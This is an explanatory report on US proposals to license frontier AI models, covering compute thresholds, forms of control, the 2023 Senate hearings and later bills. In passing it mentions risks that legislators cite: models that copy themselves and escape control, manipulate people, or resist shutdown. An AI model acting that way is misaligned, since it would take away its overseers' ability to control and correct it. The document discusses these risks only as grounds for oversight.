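# Proposals to License Frontier AI Models Before Release, and Why None Was Enacted

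## What does it mean to license an AI model before release?

A license is government permission that a company must have before it may do something. In the United States, drug makers and aircraft manufacturers need one before they sell their products, and operators of nuclear reactors need one before they start up their plants. No licensing statute in the United States or the United Kingdom requires AI developers to get the government's consent before releasing a new model, so developers decide when to release it.

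In 2023 several US senators, a number of researchers and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), proposed requiring licenses for the most capable AI models. Congress had not enacted such a requirement by December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting one of the main safety bills in Congress at the start of December, adding provisions on incident reports, disclosure and audits.

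In this debate, "license" has meant anything from a duty to register to a full government safety review. Some of the disagreement comes from people using the word in different senses.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

The proposals concern "frontier" models, a term with no settled meaning. One definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The risks include a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon, or one that evades human control. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word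 "could" because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

Other definitions are relative. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), the one adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The paper concludes that there is still no agreed definition. The definitions all describe a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time.

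A company cannot easily tell from such wording whether a rule applies to it, so lawmakers have turned to a measure they can count, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This total is usually called "compute", and a compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies. American texts repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters of machines capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, paired the 10^26 figure with a training cost above $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

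California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and adds obligations. Biden's order also required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that requirement as revoked.

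*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three advantages of using compute as a trigger: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. The second matters most for licensing, because a requirement to get permission before training cannot be triggered by test results from a model that does not yet exist.

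Training compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Algorithms improve, so the same ability takes less computation each year. Developers can also shift computation from training to use. *Beyond Training* describes a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train in one design and only 10^24 in another that computes for longer when it answers. Regulators also largely have to rely on the developer's own figure, because none has an independent technical means of checking it, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that compute may work best as an easily applied first filter, and Anderljung and colleagues had likewise proposed it only as an initial way to identify candidates. That seems right, because a threshold can settle which companies have to deal with a regulator but not whether a given model is safe enough.

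### Six forms of control, from weakest to strongest

The forms differ in who has to act first, who has to prove something, and what happens if the regulator does nothing.

The weakest requirement is disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, and the largest developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. No official has to read the report before the model is released. The law also sets no particular standard for the report's content. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers need only say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company with a thin safety plan can therefore comply if it publishes the plan, follows it and makes no materially false statement about it. The state has the burden of proving any violation.

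Registration, or notification, requires a developer to tell a government agency that it exists, or that it is training a model of a certain size. The developer can then continue without having to prove anything about safety. Biden's reporting rule worked this way. Illinois' new AI safety law includes a version of this, requiring large developers to file disclosure statements with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

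An independent audit adds an outside check. Illinois was the first American state to require one every year, under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start of the requirement. The developer hires the auditor and must show that it complies with its obligations. But the audit isn't tied to any particular release, so a bad finding can embarrass a company or expose it to penalties without holding back a model. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have required licenses for auditors but not for models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have had "licensed independent auditors" inspect the largest developers every six months.

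With a stop order, the government has to act first and carries the burden of proof. That burden can be heavy, as in a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

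Three House members outlined a bill in November 2026 that would include "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A stop order also works only if the developer can shut the system down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would require certain developers to keep that ability, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*.

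Under a deployment license, the developer may not release a model widely until it has shown the regulator that it meets a set of safety standards, and it keeps the license only while that remains true. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a stricter kind, called "approval regulation", in which the regulator bases its decision on experiments on the product itself. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made release conditional on taking part in a government testing program (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This comes close to a deployment license, but the condition is easier to meet because it requires developers to take part in testing rather than to pass.

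The strongest form is a development license, which a company needs before it starts training a model. Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons for requiring a license this early. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or an employee can leak it. Developers also use new models internally and test them with small groups before the formal launch. And a developer may intend never to release a model, and instead sell what it produces. In their sketch, the regulator would ask at this stage about pre-training risk assessment and security against theft. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they did not recommend it for the systems of 2023.

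### Licensing a company, a model or an activity

In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues write that a government could license "either the activity or the entity" at either stage. Banks in the European Union hold the second kind, a license to operate that supervisors can revoke. An AI company with such a license could release several models without applying again, but a regulator that objected to one of them might end up threatening the company's whole business.

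If each model needs its own license, the company must apply again for every new model, and someone has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The same question already arises under California's disclosure law, which applies to any "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law leaves each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

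A license can also be required for an activity, no matter who carries it out. The obvious candidate would be training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The closest existing parallel that Anderljung and colleagues offer is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, follow handling rules and admit inspectors.

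Speakers in 2023 often did not distinguish between control over training and control over publication. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, called for "a licensing regime" in remarks that Anderljung and colleagues quote. He then mentioned the models that companies were building, the amount of compute behind them, and finished models already in open circulation. A law would have to treat these separately, because the first two require control over training and the last requires control over publication.

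### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Advocates of licensing usually take one of three American agencies as their model, and officials have done the same. When the White House was weighing a clearance requirement in May 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

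The FDA examines whether a drug is safe and whether it works. The company first studies dosing and toxicity, then runs several phases of clinical trials on thousands of patients under the agency's oversight, and finally files an application with all the results. According to Salvador, FDA reviewers then have 6 to 10 months to decide, and monitoring continues once the drug is on sale. The agency's early history shows why the rule about silence matters. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a toxic liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962.

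A manufacturer takes its design for a new type of aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two work out tests that would show compliance with federal safety rules. Prototypes then go through load tests on the ground and flights in a wide range of conditions. If the results satisfy the FAA, it certifies the type. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes this type certificate from the production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build duplicates of the approved design. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them. An AI model resembles the type more than the single aircraft, since the developer trains it once and every user gets the same model.

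The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) begins regulating a reactor before there is anything to test. A company needs a construction permit to build it and an operating license to run it, and the plant must include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher see the AI counterpart in measures such as keeping a model's computers off outside networks and preventing theft of the model.

The NRC's two steps correspond fairly closely to a development license followed by a deployment license. FDA and FAA approval is closer to a deployment license alone, although both agencies are involved well before the final decision, and Mark and Scher treat the FDA as a model for requiring approval before development as well. All three agencies also have established ways to test or inspect what they license. AI had few such methods in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues noted the lack of a robust, comprehensive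 set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

### A model finished on Monday, for release on Friday

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model above 10^26 operations on a Monday and wants the public to have it on Friday.

| Form of control | What the developer must do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its transparency report and risk summaries by Friday | Release goes ahead |
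| Registration or notification | File a notice, perhaps long before Monday if the duty begins with training | Release goes ahead |
| Independent audit | Nothing special this week; open its records when the audit falls due | Release goes ahead |
| Stop order | Nothing, unless an order arrives | Release goes ahead and the model stays available |
| Deployment license | Submit its safety evidence and wait for a decision | No release, unless the law treats silence as consent after a deadline |
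| Development license | Have obtained permission before training began | Training never lawfully starts, so there is no model on Monday |

Under a deployment license, the company could release the model on Friday only if the review had run alongside training or the regulator could decide in four days. A review that took as long as the FDA's would delay the release by at least half a year. A development license alone would not affect the Friday release, provided the company had obtained it in time, which is why Anderljung and colleagues present it as a complement to a deployment license.

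What a company could do with a model before getting a license depends on how the law defines "release". SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and it exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The company's own engineers could therefore use a new model, and outside testers could evaluate it, before any transparency report was published. A deployment license with the same definition would allow the same access before the license was granted.

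The stop order is the hardest to use on this timetable. To block a release under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce would have four days to learn of the model, gather evidence of a near-term catastrophe and persuade a judge. It could still act the following week if the company ran the model on its own servers. But if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone could have downloaded a copy by then, and an order to the developer would not retrieve those copies.

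## Who asked for licensing in the 2023 Senate hearings, and what did they ask for?

The best-known requests for an AI license came at three hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on May 16, July 25 and September 12, 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Three witnesses testified at each hearing.

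Senators tended to ask two questions together: whether a model should need a license, and whether Congress should create a new agency. Several witnesses were clear about one and vague about the other. The questions are separate, since an existing department could issue licenses and a new agency could regulate without them.

### How Altman's proposal grew during the hearing

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke first on May 16. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said in his opening statement that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models above some threshold of capability. He did not mention an agency in that statement.

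His written testimony was more flexible. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold, along with incentives to comply. Congress could have followed this advice by requiring only registration, without giving any official the power to hold back a model. Altman also wanted companies to test their models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. He suggested that a broad range of experts and organizations write the standards and keep them up to date. He also did not propose a new American regulator here.

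During questioning, Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, asked which existing agency could meet the challenge. Another witness, Gary Marcus, answered that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also agreed when Graham proposed an agency that could issue and revoke the license.

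Later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license. Second, he proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. Third, he proposed an independent audit, so that outside experts as well as the company and the agency would judge whether a model met the standards.

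In a single morning, the proposal had grown from "licensing or registration" to a regulator with the power to put a developer out of business. The answer to Kennedy is the strongest version of the proposal, but his question invited bold ideas. The written testimony, which OpenAI had time to edit, is probably the better guide to what the company was prepared to accept in 2023. OpenAI later changed its position.

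### Which models would have needed a license

Altman wanted licensing for later models, as developers approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially everything), not for the models that existed then. He explained this to Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, after she said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. He also wanted lighter rules for small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects.

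Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that any law would have to define what it regulated. Altman suggested two definitions. The easier was a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, although it would have to change over time and would fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate.

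Over the course of the hearing he named three capabilities:

- copying itself and escaping "into the wild", which he gave Kennedy as an example of what safety tests should look for
- persuading or manipulating people, so as to change what they believe or do
- helping to create novel biological agents

He gave the last two to Ossoff, after first asking whether he could send a more considered list later.

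A persuasion threshold fits badly with the rest of Altman's plan, because he said he did not intend to cover models already on the market. Marcus told the same hearing about a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Read literally, the threshold might therefore have covered existing models. A law would have had to specify how much persuasion was too much, and nobody at the hearing tried to do so.

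Altman asked for requirements on development as well as release. He told Hawley that the important things were audits, adversarial testing and standards that a model must meet "before training". A regulator would have had no model to test at that stage, so it would have had to rely on Altman's second choice, the compute threshold, or on the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities.

### Marcus and the comparison with drugs

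Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the field, wanted a safety review like the FDA's. To get a license, a developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that its product's benefits outweighed the harms, and convince qualified outside scientists that it had dealt with the risks. He also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that would track products after release and could recall them.

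He told Durbin that existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could respond in some ways, but that the country needed a new agency because there were many risks, a great deal of information to keep up with, and a need for technical expertise and coordination. He also favored an international agency.

Marcus and Altman both supported licensing in principle, but Marcus's main concern was how many people would use a product. He objected to companies releasing something to 100 million people without any external review, and suggested that a release to one million or ten million would reveal problems sooner. A popular chatbot of modest ability would need approval under his rule but not under Altman's, which was based on capability and would cover a very capable model even if it were sold to only a few hundred laboratories.

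One of Marcus's own examples shows the limits of a rule based on audience size. He said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. Someone outside OpenAI had built it within weeks of the company's release of plugins for ChatGPT. Software like that has few users on its first day, so a review required only at 100 million users would have come far too late.

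Marcus had also signed the open letter of early 2023 that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. When Hawley questioned him, he said the moratorium that mattered was one on deployment until developers had good safety cases. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

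### IBM's case against a new agency

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the uses that put people at most risk. IBM called this "precision regulation". Under her proposal, companies would have to assess the effects of their high-risk systems, including bias, and consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She considered the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, very consistent with this approach.

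Graham asked IBM's witness whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, and she said, "I don't think so." When he asked whether producers of these tools should need a license, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes." IBM was thus more open to a license than to an agency.

She explained to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that waiting for a new agency could slow action on present harms, and that existing regulators had already said they could act in their own fields. Coons objected that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency alongside the existing ones, she said "absolutely". Booker then asked if she would encourage Congress to work on one. She returned to regulating uses of the technology, saying Congress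 should make sure it had the skills and resources to do so, and finished with a yes. This was a concession, although she did not describe an agency of her own.

Hirono raised the main objection to IBM's approach, which is that the same tool can write a joke or produce election fraud, so a regulator can learn little from the use about which models to worry about. The approach works tolerably well when someone identifiable is responsible for the use, such as a bank that screens loan applicants or an employer that screens job candidates. Montgomery's own examples were of this kind. A person who uses a general-purpose model to design a pathogen will not file an impact assessment, so the approach does much less to address that use.

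### What senators thought of an agency

Graham was the most direct supporter of a license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress "absolutely" had to create an agency because Congress could never keep up with the technology on its own. He compared this to the creation of regulators for the railroads and Wall Street, and said that nobody should build an AI system without a license and independent testing. Booker pointed to cars, which several federal agencies regulate.

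Hawley was doubtful because, he said, agencies usually ended up controlled by the companies they were supposed to watch. He proposed letting people who had been harmed sue AI developers in federal court. Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and argued that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit would change behavior by itself. That may be true of harms to individual consumers, but it is less convincing for the disasters Altman wanted to screen for, because the damages might exceed anything a company could pay.

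Several senators doubted whether the government could regulate AI well. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway. He told Marcus that he wasn't sure he agreed with an FDA-style review. Durbin was not sure that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise, and said an American agency would have no authority over systems built abroad.

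Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, gave the most detailed warning. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every regulatory success, and he included the FDA, which Marcus had recommended as a model. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send names. Staffing an agency would have been difficult because many of the people who best understood these models worked for the companies it would oversee. Nobody at the hearing suggested a budget or staff size.

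### July: tests, licenses and who should hold them

At the second hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal said he had concluded that "some kind of regulatory agency" was necessary, according to the transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He wanted the agency to have real enforcement power and to invest in research on countermeasures, and he cared less about its name. He also listed a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the ideas gaining support in both parties. He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House the week before, but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

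Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, based his case on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts. They found that AI tools could already supply some of the specialized knowledge needed to make such weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems could supply all the rest within two to three years.

Amodei's remedy was that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before the public could use them. Some of the testers would come from outside the company, including national security experts in government. He did not use the word "license" in his opening statement, and he left open who would decide what counted as a pass. If a public official decided, the rule would work much like a deployment license, because it would keep a model off the market until it passed. In the same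 statement, he asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, but not for a new agency.

Amodei also pointed out a weakness in his proposal. He said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, which creates the risk. He concluded that the government should fund better measurement. These limits could also imply that passing a test in 2023 would have been weak evidence that a model was safe.

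Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, explicitly called for licensing "people and organizations", who would take on standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to admit independent auditors. He wanted to license developers, whereas Altman and Marcus had mostly talked about permission for particular systems. His proposal followed from his first priority, limiting who has access to powerful AI. He was especially concerned about models that anyone can download, because a user can cheaply retrain one to spread disinformation. He proposed an immediate stop to releasing large models this way, while very few companies could make them. His opening statement called for national and international regulatory frameworks but did not specify a new agency.

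Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told senators that he supported licensing, a national agency, third-party testing and an international coordinating body. He also called for a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and compulsory recall of any system that broke the rules. He rejected in advance the objection that developers could not prevent such behavior, and argued that an AI system that harms people is not good AI.

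Russell's recall rule would have applied much sooner than Altman's license. The offenses Russell listed included defaming real individuals, and Marcus had told the May hearing about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. A strict version of the rule could have taken ordinary chatbots off the market in 2023.

Hawley spent much of his time at the July hearing on who controlled the technology. He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and said control by a handful of companies was a huge problem. He and Blumenthal had by then introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that if Congress did not act soon, its bipartisan interest could turn into partisanship and then inaction.

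### September: licensing the data center

The third hearing centered on a legislative framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had released the week before, as Conventus Law reported. It included licensing and an independent oversight body, so Hawley now backed the kind of regulator he had doubted in May. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office, lists the witnesses as Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia chief scientist William Dally, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog.

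Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" in his written testimony, quoted in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. Microsoft had already proposed in May 2023 that the government license highly capable models and the data centers behind them. At the hearing, Smith said that cloud infrastructure providers, which rent out computing power, needed to be licensed so that AI models would be deployed safely. According to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), he also wanted federal contractors to have to attest to their own compliance in order to bid for government work.

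Licensing data centers would give a regulator a second place to enforce its rules. An unlicensed developer would still need a data center to serve millions of customers, and the data center's operator could lose its own license for helping. The requirement would do little about a downloaded model that runs on a small private cluster. It would also have applied to Microsoft, which ran a large cloud business and, as Altman told the Senate, was the only company outside OpenAI to hold the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models. People soon disputed whether companies in this position had asked for licenses out of self-interest.

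Google had no witness at any of the three hearings. It preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, a position closer to IBM's than to Microsoft's or OpenAI's. RAND's Jason Matheny also asked senators for a licensing regime, but outside these three hearings.

Kennedy was still cautious in September. He expected Congress to take "baby steps" on AI rather than strike a grand bargain.

On the separate questions of a license and an agency, seven of the nine witnesses compare as follows:

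| Witness | License | New agency | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes, above a capability threshold; "licensing or registration" in writing | Yes, when senators asked; absent from his written testimony | Severe risks from future, more capable models |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | Yes, after an FDA-style review | Yes, at cabinet level | Mass release without outside review |
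| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Potentially, for some tools | No at first; softened under questioning | Risk depends on how people use AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Asked for mandatory tests that a model must pass before release | Proposed none in his opening statement; wanted funding for NIST | Help with biological weapons |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Yes, for people and organizations | Called for regulatory frameworks without specifying an agency | Misuse and loss of control |
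| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Keeping control of systems more powerful than people |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Yes, including for cloud providers | Welcomed a framework that included an oversight body | Safe deployment of models |

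## Which American proposals would have created a license or a new AI agency?

After the 2023 hearings began, two bipartisan groups of senators proposed a federal AI license in short outlines, but both dropped the license before introducing bills. An advocacy group drafted a full permit system in 2024. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most restrictive version, which combined federal approval with a pause on advanced development.

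Some senators were already working on a regulator for digital companies in general. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had a bill to create a commission for digital platforms, but the bill would not have required a license for AI models. In July 2023 Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a commission that would license the largest platforms. The license requirement depended on a company's size and market position, so it would not have covered a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

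### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", which was a plan for a law rather than a draft bill. The text from Blumenthal's office begins with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, then covers liability, national security, transparency and consumer protection.

The license would have covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and companies developing models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. GPT-4 had been available since March, so the senators evidently meant to cover existing models, whereas Altman had asked for a license only for later ones. The second group had little to do with frontier models. A start-up selling a cheap facial recognition program would have come under the same regime as OpenAI. The plan therefore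 combined a license for powerful models with the kind of use-based rule that IBM had wanted.

A company in either group would have had to register with the oversight body and give it information about its models. To qualify for a license, it would also have had to maintain four programs:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance
- reporting of adverse incidents

The body could audit companies that applied for a license. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. It would also run a public database of models and serious incidents, and report on economic effects such as job losses. Its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and companies, a worry Hawley had raised in May.

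These conditions suggest a license for the company rather than for each model, because they concern programs that the developer maintains. A licensed developer could have all four programs in working order, test a new model, and properly record that it gives real help to someone making a pathogen. The outline does not settle whether the company could then release the model. A statute could have closed this large gap by letting the body set minimum standards for test results, but the senators did not propose any.

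Even the central requirement is ambiguous. The heading promises a licensing regime, but the sentence beneath it only calls for companies to register. The power to audit companies "seeking licenses" implies that the body could turn some of them down, and this is probably what the senators intended. Still, the outline contains no standard of proof for that decision and no deadline for making it. It also leaves out:

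- any compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities
- whether a company needs the license before training or only before release
- the penalty for operating without a license
- who appoints the body's leaders, and how much money and staff they get

The section on liability is more definite. It would let the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. It would also clarify that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. Those remedies apply after an injury and would work equally well without a license.

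The framework apparently never became a licensing bill. In December 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for rules on advanced AI, praised a different proposal as "the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI systems" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, which suggests that no Blumenthal-Hawley licensing bill existed by then. When the two senators introduced a bill on frontier models in 2025, they asked a government department to recommend licensing requirements but did not impose any.

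### The Center for AI Policy's permit system

By then, the Center for AI Policy had written its own bill and was offering it to any interested member of Congress. The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) combined permits with monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The group said the bill would carry out one part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI.

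The new office would have been the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. According to *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, the bill would have sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Low-concern systems would have faced no restrictions. Developers of medium-concern systems would have had to check them every month for gains in capability. High-concern systems would have needed a permit and various safeguards, with more safeguards for systems of very high concern.

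A model can become more capable after its first release, through further training or better tools, and a single threshold does not account for this. The monthly checks would require developers to look for such gains, making them more likely to notice when a system belonged in a higher category. The checks would also impose a continuing cost on companies whose models never needed a permit.

Officials would decide on permits by judging each application as a whole against a set of rubrics, with a faster route for suitable uses. Mowshowitz thought much of this needed to be specified better. This flexibility would let officials respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, but it would also make decisions harder for developers to predict. A company denied a permit would also find it harder to prove in court that officials had made a mistake.

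The group's *Model Legislation*, revised in April 2025, based the permits on independent private audits. This would presumably have moved much of the technical work out of government and reduced its need to hire scarce experts, but the permits would have been only as reliable as the auditors. The proposal was still a model bill then, more than a year after the group first published it.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, also wants a US regulator with licensing powers. Its proposed license would have three tiers and cover models before, during and after development. The regulator would prohibit certain capabilities, including unauthorized replication and autonomous self-improvement.

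### The Romney group's license, and the bill without one

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a plan that dealt only with extreme risks. They wanted responses from the public and interested groups by May 17, according to Reed's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Romney called the plan a starting point for discussion.

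Their framework was shorter than a bill but much more precise than Blumenthal and Hawley's. It would apply only to future models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model also had to be broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development, according to AGORA's copy of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). A developer would have to notify the government before training, build in safeguards, protect the model against theft and get a license before release.

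The license came in tiers that determined how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model could get a license for open-source release. A riskier one might go only to vetted customers, or to the public with limits on its use. This was a sensible way to treat open-weight models, because the regulator could let a company sell access without letting it publish the weights.

The senators proposed four possible regulators without choosing among them: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a coordinating body drawn from several agencies. They modeled the coordinating body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. They did not specify penalties.

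An evaluation under the framework would consider only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could escape human control, objected to this limit in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), arguing that a highly autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. The objection is fair because, under the framework as written, officials would have had no grounds to refuse a license to a model that resisted shutdown if it had adequate safeguards against the four threats.

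The group introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as an additional sponsor. The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and added radiological threats to the list. It settled who would decide by proposing an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed official, and authorized $50 million for the office.

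But the bill no longer required a license. The procedure would have worked as follows:

1. The office designs an evaluation. It measures how much a model adds to what a person could do toward a weapon or cyberattack without it.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model, then sends in the results with a written notice.
3. The head of the office may start a review. Any review must end within 90 days of the office's accepting the notice.
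4. If the review finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the risks, the head of the office may prohibit deployment, and must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for a second review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a limit of 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

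This is a veto rather than a license, because the office could choose not to review a model, and the developer would then need no permission. The bill also does not expressly require the developer to wait for a decision. A company could apparently release a model four days after filing its notice, while the office still had almost three months to decide. The Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation, which might have solved this. Without such a rule, people could have copied an open-weight model before the office prohibited it.

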